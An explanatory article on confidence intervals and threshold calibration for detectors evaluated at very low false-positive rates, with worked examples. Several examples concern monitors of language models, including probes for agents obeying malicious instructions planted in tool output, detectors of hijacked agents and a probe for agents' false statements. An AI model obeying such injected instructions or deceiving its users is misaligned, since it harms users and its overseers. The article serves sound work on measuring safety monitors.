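# Statistical uncertainty in detection rates at very low false-positive rates

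## What a detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate measures

The true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate measures how well a detector works when false alarms have to be rare. A detector here is any procedure that takes an example and returns a number that should be high when the example has some property of interest. For instance, it might score emails for whether they are spam, or chatbot conversations for whether the user wants help with a cyberattack. An operator picks a cut-off and treats every example above it as a suspected case. The measure is the share of real cases that score above the cut-off when only a small, stated fraction of harmless examples, typically 1% or 0.1%, also score above it. Researchers report it in computer security, privacy research and work on monitoring language models.

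### Detectors that read a model's activations

A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) it processes into a succession of long vectors, its activations. A *probe* is a small classifier that developers train on these vectors to predict whether the text has a given property. Probes are attractive mainly because they require little extra computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that the monitored model computes its activations anyway, so the only added computation is running the probe. Their findings informed the probes that Google has deployed in Gemini against misuse. The simplest design, a linear probe, multiplies each coordinate of the activation by a learned weight and adds up the results.

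A *reading vector* produces a score by the same multiplication and addition, but its weights are often the mean activation of examples that have the property minus the mean activation of examples that lack it. The score is the dot product of these weights with a new activation. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) scores texts for the presence of a concept this way. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) uses a similar method that compares the angle between the new activation and each of the two means.

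The natural baseline for both is a prompted model, which is a language model given the text and asked to judge whether it has the property. This needs no access to activations, but it can double the cost of serving a request if the judging model is about as large as the monitored one. Its output is also coarser. The prompted classifier that Kramár and colleagues tested returns a decision without a score, and a judge that rates texts 0, 1 or 2 has only three possible scores. An operator may therefore find no setting that gives a false-positive rate of exactly 0.1%.

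### Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

Call an example *positive* if it has the property and *negative* if it lacks it, and write n1 and n0 for the number of positives and negatives in a data set. The *score* is the number a detector gives an example, and the *threshold* is the value above which the operator flags the example. Here is a made-up data set of ten, with n1 = 5 and n0 = 5, in order of score:

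| Score | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | pos. | neg. | pos. | pos. | pos. | neg. | neg. | pos. | neg. | neg. |

The *true-positive rate* (TPR), also known as recall, is the share of positives above the threshold. The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of negatives above it. Each threshold gives one pair of rates, its *operating point*:

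| Threshold | Positives flagged | Negatives flagged | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 20% | 0% |
| 5.5 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 80% | 20% |
| 3.5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 80% | 60% |
| 2.5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 100% | 60% |

Plotting TPR against FPR for all possible thresholds gives the *receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve*. The area under it, the *AUROC*, is the probability that a randomly drawn positive scores higher than a randomly drawn negative, with ties counting half. The toy data contain 5 × 5 = 25 such pairs. The positive with score 10 outscores all five negatives, the positives with scores 8, 7 and 6 outscore four each, and the positive with score 3 outscores two. The positive scores higher in 19 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.76. A detector that scores at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and its TPR equals its FPR at every threshold. Chance performance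 is therefore a TPR of 5% at a 5% FPR, as *AudioTrace* (2026) notes, and a TPR of 0.1% at a 0.1% FPR.

If the negative that scored 9 had scored 0 instead, the AUROC would rise moderately, from 0.76 to 0.92. The TPR at an FPR of zero would jump from 20% to 80%, even with the same positives, because the threshold could drop from 9.5 to 5.5 without flagging any negatives. The detection rate at very low FPRs depends on the scores of the highest-scoring negatives, whereas the AUROC averages over all positive-negative pairs, so any one example has less effect on it.

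A high AUROC does not guarantee useful detection at a strict threshold. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, trained monitors on the activations of an AI agent to predict whether it would obey a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. One monitor reached an AUROC of 0.922 over single attempts. At a threshold set in advance for a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. Part of the gap arises because each case comprised ten attempts and an alarm on any harmless attempt counted as a false alarm for the whole case, which pushes the threshold up. An operator who has to limit false alarms per task would count in much the same way.

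### Why the false-positive rate has to be so low

Suppose an assistant handles a million conversations, 100 of which are true cases. At an FPR of 0.1%, the 999,900 harmless conversations produce about 1,000 false alarms. If the TPR is 50%, the detector also flags 50 true cases. Just under 5% of the roughly 1,050 flags are therefore correct.

This share of correct flags is the *precision*. With π for the *prevalence*, the fraction of examples that are positive, it is

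precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

When π is tiny, precision depends mainly on the FPR. Raising the TPR from 50% to 100% would lift the precision in the example only to about 9%. Keeping the TPR at 50% and cutting the FPR to 0.01% would lift it to 33%, while at an FPR of 1% only one flag in 200 would be correct. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument for systems that detect break-ins on computer networks, and concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in their performance.

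The same arithmetic applies to current monitors. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 and a threshold set to catch 80% of attacks. If 2% of the agent's runs are attacks, 7.6% of the detector's alerts are correct. If 0.1% of runs are attacks, that share falls to 0.4%.

Evaluators report TPR and FPR rather than just precision because precision on a test set depends on the mix of classes they chose. On a set with equal numbers of positives and negatives, the detector with a 50% TPR and a 0.1% FPR would have a precision of 99.8%. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text-safety service, warns of this and recomputes precision for assumed prevalences of 1%, 5% and 10%. TPR and FPR do not depend on the mix, and readers can use them to calculate precision at whatever prevalence they expect.

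### Where the metric became standard

Machine learning researchers report TPR at 0.1% FPR mainly because of *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021). A membership inference attack tries to tell whether a particular example was in a model's training data. Researchers had mostly judged such attacks by accuracy on a balanced set or by AUROC. Carlini and colleagues objected that these metrics are averages, and that privacy should not be judged by the average case. An attack that identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses on the rest has the same accuracy as one that is right 50.05% of the time on every user, but only the first exposes anyone.

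One real attack flags an example as a training member when the model's loss on it is low, meaning that the model predicts its label well. Against an image classifier trained on 25,000 pictures, with another 25,000 as non-members, the attack had a balanced accuracy of about 60%. But among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time, and at an FPR of 0.1% its TPR was 0%. Another attack, with an accuracy of 53.5%, reached a TPR of 2.2% at the same FPR.

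They therefore asked for the full ROC curve on logarithmic axes, with TPR at a fixed low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, as an optional summary. Linear axes squeeze all FPRs below 0.1% into a thousandth of the plot's width, whereas a logarithmic axis gives each tenfold reduction in FPR the same width. They noted that low-FPR evaluation was already normal in many areas of computer security. They also had plenty of data. An FPR of 0.1% corresponds to 25 of their 25,000 non-member pictures, but to less than one text in a test set of a few hundred.

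*A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) describes comparing attacks by TPR at low FPRs as standard practice. The metric has since spread to other tasks. In *WAVEDETECT*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) use TPR at 0.1% FPR for detectors of machine-written text. Their results show that the metric can reveal a large difference between detectors with similar AUROCs. RADAR and Binoculars, two existing detectors, have AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.84 but TPRs of 0.9% and 35.8%.

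Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) tested membership inference in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* by re-running a stage of the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model. They decided by coin flip which document of each matched pair went into the training data. Over 4,832 pairs, their main attack had an AUROC of 0.767. Its TPR was 3.8% at 1% FPR and 0.19% at 0.1% FPR. The last rate corresponds to about nine documents, when about five would be expected by chance.

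### The true rate and its estimate

All these percentages come from test sets, which are samples. An operator cares about the rates over the *population*, meaning all the examples, past and future, on which the detector might run. For a threshold t, the true FPR is the probability that a random negative from the population scores above t, and the true TPR is the same probability for a random positive. The TPR at 0.1% FPR is the true TPR at the threshold where the true FPR is 0.1%. An evaluator has to estimate both that threshold and the TPR there from counts in the test set.

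The population needs to be stated because the true detection and false-positive rates can differ from one population to another. For a detector of hijacked agents, *What Standard Evaluations Hide* reports that precision at 2% prevalence is 11.7% when all negatives are ordinary benign runs and 3.9% when all are "hard" ones. If the negatives in the test set don't represent the population of interest, no calculation on the test scores alone can correct for that.

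A calculation can express the uncertainty from sampling. A *confidence interval* is a range computed from the data by a stated procedure. The procedure's *coverage* is how often the range would contain the true value if the sampling were repeated many times. A procedure for 95% intervals should have 95% coverage, but some popular ones fall well short of that on small samples. Even with thousands of documents in each class, Banaei and colleagues give a 95% interval of 2.9% to 4.8% for the TPR of 3.8% at 1% FPR.

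One source of error in smaller test sets is having too few positives to measure the TPR accurately. If a detector with a true TPR of 50% at a given threshold is tested on 20 positives, chance alone will put the measured TPR at 35% or lower, or at 65% or higher, in about a quarter of tests. With 200 positives, an error that large almost never happens.

The other problem is a shortage of negatives, which leaves the threshold in the wrong place. In a side experiment with about 100 pairs per condition, Banaei and colleagues note that one or two negatives determine the threshold for a 1% FPR, and they do not treat the resulting TPRs as precise. A misplaced threshold matters more where the ROC curve is steeper, and the curve can be very steep. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for false statements by AI agents with an AUROC of 0.979, tested on 37 positives. Its TPR is 18.9% at a 1% FPR, 56.8%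 at 2% and 100% at 5%. (The FPR here is per conversation turn, and the TPR is per whole run.) An evaluator who aimed for 1% but unknowingly set a threshold with a true FPR of 2% would report three times the correct detection rate. Testing more positives would narrow the confidence interval around that figure without correcting it.

Evaluators can distinguish the two errors by choosing the threshold on a *calibration set* and measuring its performance on a separate *test set*. Kramár and colleagues, for example, choose each threshold on validation data and report errors on test data. Once the threshold is fixed, uncertainty in the TPR at that threshold comes only from the positives in the test set. The threshold may still miss the intended FPR. In Gao's experiment, thresholds set for a 10% FPR produced FPRs between 18.7% and 20.0% on the test set.

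## Confidence intervals for a rate when the threshold is fixed in advance

When the threshold comes from separate data, each test example simply scores above it or does not. If the true FPR at that threshold is p, and the negatives are independent draws from the population, the number k of false positives among n negatives follows a binomial distribution:

P(k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k).

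The same formula holds for the number of positives above the threshold, with n1 in place of n0 and the true TPR in place of the true FPR. A confidence interval for either rate therefore needs only two counts, the number of examples in that class above the threshold and the total number in the class.

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) used this design to test probes for harmful requests. Schwarz set each threshold at the fifth percentile of the scores of 100 harmful requests, then applied it unchanged to 70 new pairs, each with a harmful and a harmless request on the same topic. For one Llama model, 69 of the 70 harmless requests scored above the threshold. That count is binomial even though the threshold performed very badly on these requests. If Schwarz had instead picked the threshold by looking at the 70 harmless scores, that choice would have determined the count, and the binomial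 formula would no longer apply.

These intervals also assume that the negatives are independent. A set of 1,000 negatives made up of ten paraphrases of each of 100 prompts carries less information than 1,000 unrelated prompts, so intervals computed with n = 1,000 would usually be too narrow.

### The exact interval

The Clopper-Pearson interval (1934) contains every true rate that a binomial test would not reject given the observed count. Suppose a detector flags 2 of 1,000 negatives. If the true FPR were 1%, the chance of 2 or fewer false positives would be only 0.3%, so a two-sided test at the usual 5% level rejects 1%. If the true FPR were 0.5%, the chance would be 12%, so the interval includes 0.5%. The upper limit is 0.72%, the true FPR at which this chance is 2.5%. The lower limit is 0.024%, the true FPR at which the chance of 2 or more false positives is 2.5%.

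In general, the limits p_L and p_U of an interval with confidence level 1 − α solve

P(k or more | p_L) = α/2 and P(k or fewer | p_U) = α/2.

As Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, explains, the solutions are quantiles of beta distributions, a family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. Write B(q; a, b) for the value below which a share q of the beta distribution with parameters a and b lies. Then

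p_L = B(α/2; k, n − k + 1) and p_U = B(1 − α/2; k + 1, n − k),

except that p_L is 0 when k = 0 and p_U is 1 when k = n. Most statistical software has a function for these quantiles.

The interval misses the true rate only if the observed count falls in one of two tails, each with a probability of at most 2.5%. Its coverage is therefore at least 95% for every p and n, which is why statisticians call it exact. The coverage is usually higher than 95%, because counts are whole numbers and a tail rarely has a probability of exactly 2.5%.

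### Three approximate intervals

Most textbooks teach the Wald interval. With p̂ = k/n for the observed rate and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

p̂ ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

It treats p̂ as normally distributed around p, with a standard error estimated from p̂ itself. The Wilson interval also relies on the normal approximation, but it tests each candidate p with the standard error that this p would imply, √(p(1 − p)/n). Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives

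(k + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z/(n + z²) × √(n p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4).

The centre of this interval lies between p̂ and one half, and the interval never extends below 0 or above 1.

The Jeffreys interval comes from Bayesian statistics. It starts from a prior distribution for p, the beta distribution with both parameters equal to one half, and updates it with the data. Its limits are

B(α/2; k + ½, n − k + ½) and B(1 − α/2; k + ½, n − k + ½),

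with the lower limit set to 0 when k = 0 and the upper limit set to 1 when k = n.

The next table applies all four methods to 2 false positives in 1,000 negatives. The last two columns give each method's actual coverage for test sets of 1,000 negatives at two possible true FPRs. Coverage is the total binomial probability of the counts whose intervals contain the true rate.

| Method | 95% interval for 2 in 1,000 | Coverage if the true FPR is 0.1% | Coverage if the true FPR is 0.3% |
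|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | −0.08% to 0.48% | 63% | 80% |
| Wilson | 0.05% to 0.73% | 92% | 97% |
| Jeffreys | 0.04% to 0.64% | 98% | 92% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.02% to 0.72% | 98% | 99% |

The choice of method matters much less for rates near 50%. If a detector catches 50 of 100 positives, the Wald interval for the TPR is 40.2% to 59.8%, the Wilson interval 40.4% to 59.6% and the Clopper-Pearson interval 39.8% to 60.2%.

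### Why the Wald interval fails near 0 and 1

The Wald interval can include negative FPRs, which are impossible, but its more serious defect is that its width depends on the observed rate. A test set that happens to contain few false positives therefore gives an estimate that is too low and an interval that is too narrow. With no false positives, the interval shrinks to the single point 0%. At a true FPR of 0.1%, this happens in 37% of test sets of 1,000 negatives, which accounts for nearly all of the missing coverage in the table. The same problem arises for rates near 100%. For the 69 of 70 harmless requests in Schwarz's experiment, the Wald interval runs from 95.8% to 101.4%, while the Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 92.3% to just under 100%.

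The coverage of the 95% Wald interval does not improve steadily with more data. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that for a true rate of 0.5%, coverage climbs to 94.5% at n = 591 and then drops to 79.2% at n = 592. When exactly one event occurs, the interval's upper limit is about 2.958/n, which is just above 0.5% at n = 591 and just below it at n = 592. At n = 592 the interval therefore misses the true rate whenever there is exactly one event, which has a probability of about 15%.

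Textbooks often permit the Wald interval when the expected number of events is at least 5 or 10. According to Brown and colleagues, coverage in large samples can still fall to 87.5% with a minimum of 5 and to 92.6% with a minimum of 10. An evaluator also cannot check the condition, because the expected number depends on the unknown rate. If the FPR were 0.1%, an expected number of 10 would require 10,000 negatives.

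The Wald interval is common in evaluations of language models, usually as a standard error based on the central limit theorem. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against this practice for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated test results for models whose true accuracy was equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, nominal 95% Wald intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Intervals from the usual bootstrap also fell short, but Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior came close to the stated level even with very few questions. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson and Bayesian intervals, and note that the Python library SciPy computes Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals from the numbers of successes and trials.

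The 92.5% coverage, short of the intended 95%, is an average over all accuracies, and only 1% of the simulated models would have had a true accuracy below 1%. False-positive rates of interest are nearly always below 1%, where coverage can be as low as the 63% in the table. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated grouped questions, such as several questions about one passage. The normal approximation failed on small samples of these even with the standard correction for grouping, so the correction does not make the approximation reliable for a small set of paraphrased prompts.

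### When there are no false positives

A detector that flags none of 200 negatives has an observed FPR of 0%. To find the highest true FPR that is still plausible, consider that the chance of no false positives among n negatives is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% bound is the p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

The approximation, known as the *rule of three*, relies on ln(1 − p) being close to −p when p is small, and on ln(0.05) being −2.996. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that surgeons use it to interpret reports of zero complications in groups of more than 30 patients.

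For 0 false positives in 200 negatives, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.5%, and the exact calculation gives 1.49%. A clean result on 200 negatives is thus compatible with an FPR fifteen times as high as a target of 0.1%. A detector with a true FPR of 1% would produce no false positives on such a test 13% of the time. Schwarz makes the same point about a set of 250 harmless prompts, where zero observed false blocks would not settle the risk in the population. By the rule of three, the FPR could still be as high as 1.2%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 negatives with no false positives.

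The rule also works for missed detections. Gao's monitor caught none of 38 hijacked cases, but its true TPR could be as high as 7.6% if the cases are independent. That is above the 5% false-alarm rate intended for its threshold, so the result does not show that the monitor was worse than chance.

The 3/n figure is a one-sided bound, so the whole 5% risk of error is that the true rate is higher. A two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% on each side. For zero events, *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions* (Agresti and Coull, 1998) gives the upper limit of this interval as about 3.69/n, which is 1.8% for 0 in 200.

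A one-sided bound suits a claim that sets a limit in one direction, such as "the FPR is at most 1%" or "the TPR is at least 80%". A two-sided interval suits a description of performance, because readers may care about errors in either direction. For instance, someone comparing a measured FPR with a published one needs to know how low the rate could be as well as how high. Evaluators should choose between the two before they see the counts and state which one they report. Otherwise, a one-sided 3/n bound for a detector with no false positives may appear beside two-sided intervals for other detectors and make that detector look better than it should.

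Two papers object to basing decisions on such bounds. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a deliberately cautious upper bound can backfire when used in a later calculation, and recommends a full probability distribution that includes what is already known about the event. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such bounds compounds their pessimism. Both objections are sound when the aim is a best estimate of expected harm, but they have less force when a developer has to convince someone else that a rate is low, because the developer's prior knowledge is then part of what is in dispute.

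### The dispute over exact intervals

Statisticians have argued for decades about whether guaranteed coverage is worth a wider interval. Agresti and Coull consider the Clopper-Pearson interval too cautious for most purposes. They averaged coverage over all true rates from 0 to 1, weighted equally. For samples of 100, nominal 95% intervals averaged 96.5% coverage with Clopper-Pearson, 95.1% with Wilson's method and 92.2% with Wald's. They think most users take "95% confidence" to mean that a method is right about 95% of the time across many problems, and the Wilson interval comes closest to that.

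Brown and colleagues agree, and call the exact interval "wastefully conservative" unless a user insists on guaranteed coverage. They recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for samples of up to 40, and the Agresti–Coull interval, a simplified relative of the Wilson interval, for larger ones. For 95% confidence, the Agresti–Coull interval amounts to adding two successes and two failures to the data and applying the Wald formula.

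Several statisticians who commented on the paper by Brown and colleagues disagreed. George Casella held that a 95% interval should have 95% coverage. Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta objected to the idea that coverage above the stated level is as bad as coverage below it. They pointed to other exact methods that give shorter intervals than Clopper-Pearson. Thulin, however, notes that these methods have awkward properties. With some, a 90% interval may extend beyond the 95% interval for the same data. Brown and colleagues replied to the commenters that most statistical models are approximations, so a guarantee derived from a model is only approximate too. They conceded that the binomial model is sometimes an exception.

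Thulin showed that the Clopper-Pearson interval's coverage guarantee makes it wider than the Wilson or Jeffreys interval by about 1/n on average, almost regardless of the true rate. For a TPR measured on 40 positives, that adds 2.5 percentage points to an interval already about 30 points wide. To get an expected width of 5 points, an evaluator would need about 40 more examples with the Clopper-Pearson method than with the Jeffreys method.

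Much of the case for approximate intervals rests on their average coverage over all possible rates, which is a poor guide to their coverage at very low FPRs. Rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of an equally weighted average, yet this is where the coverage of approximate intervals dips most. Thulin reports that for n = 250 and true rates between 1% and 99%, coverage falls as low as about 88% for the Jeffreys interval and about 93% for the Wilson interval. The Wilson interval's coverage is even lower closer to zero, where Agresti and Coull themselves found 83.8% for n = 100 at a true rate of 0.2%.

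The dip in the Wilson interval's coverage does not undermine a claim that the FPR is small. It happens when the true rate is so low that no false positives are expected, but one occurs anyway. The lower limit is then slightly too high, so the evaluator overstates the FPR. When there are only a few false positives, the Wilson upper limit is slightly higher than the exact one (0.73% versus 0.72% for 2 in 1,000).

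The Jeffreys interval can be dangerously optimistic, with an upper bound below the true FPR. For 0 false positives in 200 negatives, its one-sided 95% upper bound is 0.95%. If the true FPR is 1%, 13% of test sets of that size contain no false positives, and the bound is too low for all of them. Brown and colleagues fix the two-sided version by substituting the exact limit when the count is zero.

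For a safety claim, such as a statement to a regulator that a monitor's FPR does not exceed some value, the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound is the better choice. The claim is about one detector, so a method that does well on average over other rates is not enough. Understating the FPR is also a more serious mistake than overstating it. With 2 false positives in 1,000, the exact Clopper-Pearson bound is 0.63%, only slightly above the Jeffreys bound of 0.55%. Thulin notes that some regulatory authorities require exact intervals. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) report in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* that the US Food and Drug Administration requires confidence intervals of some kind for medical devices that use AI, and they argue that a method should first be reliable and only then precise.

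The reply by Brown and colleagues is partly right here, since the negatives in a test set are rarely a random sample of what a deployed detector will encounter. But that uncertainty adds to the sampling error, so an interval that understates the sampling error understates the total uncertainty even more. The Wilson interval is a good default for a TPR in the middle of the range when the TPR is reported only to describe how well a detector works.

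### A joint region for the operating point

When the threshold is chosen in advance, the FPR and TPR must both be estimated, so each needs a confidence interval. The two intervals form a rectangle on the ROC plot. If each has 95% coverage and the positives and negatives are independent samples, the rectangle contains the true operating point with a probability of only 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%.

Two 97.5% intervals solve this. Each misses its true rate with a probability of at most 2.5%, so the chance that at least one misses is at most 5%. This argument, the Bonferroni correction, does not require the two counts to be independent, so it also works for matched designs like Schwarz's, where the harmful and harmless requests in a pair share a topic and their scores may be correlated.

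Suppose a detector flags 2 of 1,000 negatives and 50 of 100 positives. The 97.5% Clopper-Pearson intervals are 0.017% to 0.81% for the FPR and 38.5% to 61.5% for the TPR. The FPR is far more uncertain in relative terms, since its upper limit is almost fifty times its lower limit.

Much of this uncertainty carries over to the precision. If one example in 10,000 is positive, the observed rates imply that 2.4% of flags are correct. Within the rectangle, the precision ranges from 0.5%, where the FPR is highest and the TPR lowest, to 27% at the opposite corner. These limits are cautious, because both rates would have to be at the far ends of their intervals at once. Even if the evaluator knew that the TPR was exactly 50%, the range would be 0.6% to 23%, so testing more negatives would narrow it much more than testing more positives.

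A safety claim usually needs only a maximum FPR and a minimum TPR. The evaluator can use a one-sided 97.5% confidence bound for each, which is the corresponding end of the two-sided 95% interval. In the example, the evaluator could state with 95% confidence that both the FPR is at most 0.72% and the TPR is at least 39.8%.

The rectangle describes one threshold, whatever its true FPR is. It does not give the TPR at an FPR of exactly 0.2%, even though that is the observed rate. If the threshold's true FPR is 0.6% and the ROC curve is steep, the TPR at 0.2% could be well below 38.5%.

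## Setting a threshold at 0.1% false positives from a limited number of negatives

Evaluators usually estimate the threshold for a 0.1% FPR by lowering it until 0.1% of the negatives in their sample score above it. A different sample would give a different threshold. In *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression*, Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2023) prove that an attack has exactly the intended FPR if its threshold is the corresponding quantile of scores in the whole population of non-members. An attacker can only estimate that quantile.

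### Measured rates move in steps

With n0 negatives, the measured FPR can only be 0, 1/n0, 2/n0 and so on. With 200 negatives, the smallest value above zero is 0.5%. A test set with fewer than 1,000 negatives cannot produce a measured FPR of 0.1%, so its "TPR at 0.1% FPR" is usually the share of positives that score higher than every negative. On such a test set, the TPR at 0.01% FPR and the TPR at 0% FPR are equal.

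Papers on low-FPR methods tend to ignore the case where the target FPR times the number of negatives is not a whole number. In *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-Unlabeled Data*, Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026) train classifiers to do well within a chosen range of FPRs, and assume for simplicity that this product is a whole number, as earlier papers did. For a target of 0.1%, that is true only if the number of negatives is a multiple of 1,000.

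When the highest-scoring negative sets the threshold, one labelling error can decide the result. Suppose one of 200 negatives is really a positive that the annotators missed. A good detector will give it a high score, which raises the threshold and lowers the detector's measured TPR.

### The true false-positive rate of the chosen threshold

Suppose the evaluator sets the threshold at the (k+1)th highest negative score and flags everything strictly above it. This produces k false positives, so the measured FPR is k/n0. The evaluator then needs to know the probability that the true FPR exceeds some value f.

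Let t* be the threshold whose true FPR is exactly f. The chosen threshold has a higher FPR than f if it lies below t*. This happens exactly when k or fewer of the sampled negatives score above t*. Each negative has a probability f of scoring above t*, so the number that do is binomial:

P(true FPR > f) = P(k or fewer | f).

Equivalently, the true FPR follows a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n0 − k. The result requires independent negatives and scores without ties, but it does not depend on how good the detector is or how its scores are distributed.

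The same distribution appears in conformal prediction, a family of methods that use a calibration set to put guarantees on a model's error rate. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) describes a case with 30 calibration examples and a target error rate of 10%. The true error rate has a 15% chance of exceeding 15% and a 4% chance of exceeding 20%.

The next table applies the formula to four test sets. In each, the threshold is the lowest one whose measured FPR does not exceed 0.1%.

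| Negatives | False positives (k) | Mean true FPR | 95% range of true FPR | One-sided 95% upper bound | Chance that true FPR exceeds 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0 | 2.7% | 0.07% to 9.7% | 8.0% | 96% |
| 200 | 0 | 0.50% | 0.013% to 1.8% | 1.5% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.20% | 0.024% to 0.56% | 0.47% | 74% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.11% | 0.055% to 0.18% | 0.17% | 58% |

With 1,000 negatives, the measured FPR is on target, but the true FPR is on average twice as high. The n0 sampled scores divide the population of negatives into n0 + 1 groups, each containing an equal share on average. When k of the sampled scores are above the threshold, the k + 1 highest groups lie above it, so the mean true FPR is (k + 1)/(n0 + 1), while the measured FPR is k/n0. The difference is negligible when k is large, but when k = 0 the measured FPR is zero and misses the true FPR entirely.

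The upper bounds in the table equal the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bounds for k false positives in n0 negatives. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound therefore remains valid when the evaluator sets the threshold using the same negatives, provided k was fixed in advance. The lower limits differ, however. For 1 false positive in 1,000, the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval starts at 0.0025%, about a tenth of the lower limit in the table.

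A detector whose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and a mean of 0 for negatives and 2 for positives, has an AUROC of 0.92 and a true TPR of 13.8% at 0.1% FPR. If an evaluator sets the threshold at the highest of 200 negative scores, the TPR will be between 5% and 46% in 95% of samples. That range assumes an unlimited supply of positives, so all of the variation comes from the negatives. With 10,000 negatives and k = 10, the range is 10% to 18%.

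The problem also affects less strict targets. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) ranked detectors of machine-written text by their TPR at 5% FPR. It set a separate threshold for each of eight kinds of text, such as news and recipes, using 200 human-written documents of each kind. With a threshold at the eleventh-highest human score, 10 of the 200 documents are false positives, or exactly 5%, but the 95% range for the true FPR is 2.8% to 9.0%.

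According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), a calibration set of 1,000 examples is enough for most purposes. This is reasonable for a target error rate of 10% but not for 0.1%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance of the true error rate as f(1 − f)/(n + 2) for a target f and n calibration examples. With n = 1,000, the standard deviation is about 0.95 percentage points at a target of 10%, or roughly a tenth of the target. At a target of 0.1%, it is about 0.1 percentage points, as large as the target.

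### How many negatives a guarantee takes

*Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (Hulsman, 2022) compares two ways to guarantee a target FPR. Standard conformal prediction keeps the error rate at or below the target on average over possible calibration sets. A *tolerance region*, which statisticians developed in the 1940s, keeps it at or below the target with a stated probability, such as 95%.

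For the average guarantee, (k + 1)/(n0 + 1) must be no higher than the target. Even with k = 0, a target of 0.1% requires at least 999 negatives. With fewer, the conformal procedure sets the threshold to infinity and the detector flags nothing. With exactly 999, the true FPR still has a 37% chance of exceeding 0.1%. An operator who calibrates a monitor once uses a single threshold, so a guarantee that averages over calibration sets offers little assurance about that threshold's FPR.

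For the guarantee with a stated probability, let δ be the acceptable risk that the true FPR exceeds the target f. With k = 0, the chance of exceeding it is (1 − f)^n0, so the evaluator needs

n0 ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − f).

For small f, this is the rule of three again. The minimum numbers for both guarantees are:

| Target FPR | Negatives needed for the average guarantee | Negatives needed for 95% confidence |
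|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

These minimums allow no false positives in the calibration set. With more negatives, the evaluator can allow some. In a set of 10,000 negatives, 0.1% is 10 false positives, but the evaluator can allow only 4 to be 95% confident that the true FPR is at most 0.1%. Allowing 4 leaves a 2.9% chance that the true FPR exceeds 0.1%, and allowing 5 raises that chance to 6.7%.

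### Neyman-Pearson classification

Tong, Feng and Li (2016) turned this calculation into a general procedure in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. Neyman-Pearson classification keeps the rate of one type of error below a set limit while minimizing the rate of the other.

The algorithm works with any detector that produces a score. It randomly splits the negatives in half and trains the detector on the positives and one half of the negatives. It then scores the other half and computes P(k or fewer | f) for each possible k. The threshold is the (k+1)th highest score for the largest k at which this probability is at most δ. If no k qualifies, there are too few negatives. Users can repeat the random split several times and flag an example if at least half of the detectors flag it. In simulations by Tong and colleagues, this lowered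 the false-negative rate and made it less variable.

One test of the procedure used the pair of normal distributions above, with a target FPR of 5% and 1,000 simulated data sets, each with about 500 negatives among 1,000 examples. Choosing the lowest threshold with a measured FPR of at most 5% kept the true FPR below 5% in only about half of the data sets. This is close to the result from the binomial formula, which gives a 55% chance that the true FPR exceeds 5% when 25 of 500 negatives are false positives. Five-fold cross-validation, which averages the measured FPR over five parts of the data, was no better. The Neyman-Pearson threshold met the target in at least 95% of the data sets, as intended.

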